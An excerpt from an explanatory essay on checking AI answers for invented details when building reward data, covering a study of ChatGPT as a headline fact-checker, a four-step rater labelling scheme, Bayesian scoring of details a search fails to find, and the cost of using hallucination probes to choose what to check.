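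When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, people's belief in the headline fell by about 13 points. When it gave an uncertain answer about a false headline, belief in the headline rose by about 9 points, perhaps because people expected it to clearly reject false claims. The model, GPT-3.5, is long out of date, and a current one with web search should make fewer mistakes. But people may also trust a more accurate checker more, in which case each remaining mistake could do more damage.

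If a true detail is wrongly flagged as invented in reward data, a model trained on that data would learn to leave out something true. A critique should therefore include the evidence for its verdict or, if the checker is unsure, what the checker searched for and couldn't find.

### A labelling scheme for the reply about colds

These results suggest a way to label the reply about antibiotics and colds:

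1. The rater writes down the gist, checks it and scores it separately.
2. The rater next checks any detail that someone might act on, such as a dose. This reply has none.
3. The rater then checks the detail on which most of the others depend, which is the citation. If the paper doesn't exist, the date, the number of adults and the finding have no source. If it does exist, the rater still has to check what it says.
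4. The rater labels each detail as supported, contradicted, not found or not checked.

The label "not found" needs the most care. Obeso and colleagues counted unconfirmed items as hallucinated, while *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* lets them pass. A better score would depend on how likely the search was to find the detail if it were real. Suppose that 70% of such details are real, and that a search finds 95% of real papers by title but only 40% of real facts from obscure sources. When the search finds nothing, the chance that the detail is invented is

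> Paper: 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.90
>
> Obscure fact: 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.42

If a true detail scores 1 point and an invented one −3, as in the earlier example, the missing paper would score −2.6 on average and the obscure fact −0.7. An honest answer that mentions no trial would score 0 for details, and one that cites a real trial would score 1. The rater should score the Harlow and Dente trial as one detail instead of four, because it is a single invention.

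Wu and Aji's experts spent about two minutes on a pair of answers. Searching two databases for the paper, at two minutes each, would raise that to about six minutes if the other answer gave the same advice without mentioning a trial. At $15 an hour, $15,000 would then buy 10,000 checked comparisons instead of 30,000 unchecked ones. The smaller set could still be better value if raters would otherwise miss most invented details.

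Longer answers take more time to check. Professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per biography in one project that Tian and colleagues cite. Highlights could save time if raters used them to choose which details to check, rather than which to believe. In an answer with 20 details, one of them invented, a probe like Obeso and colleagues' would flag 2.6 details on average. Checking those would take about five minutes, and there would be a 70% chance that the invented detail was among them, compared with 15% for three details picked at random. Raters should still check a few unflagged details so that the developer can learn which inventions the probe misses.
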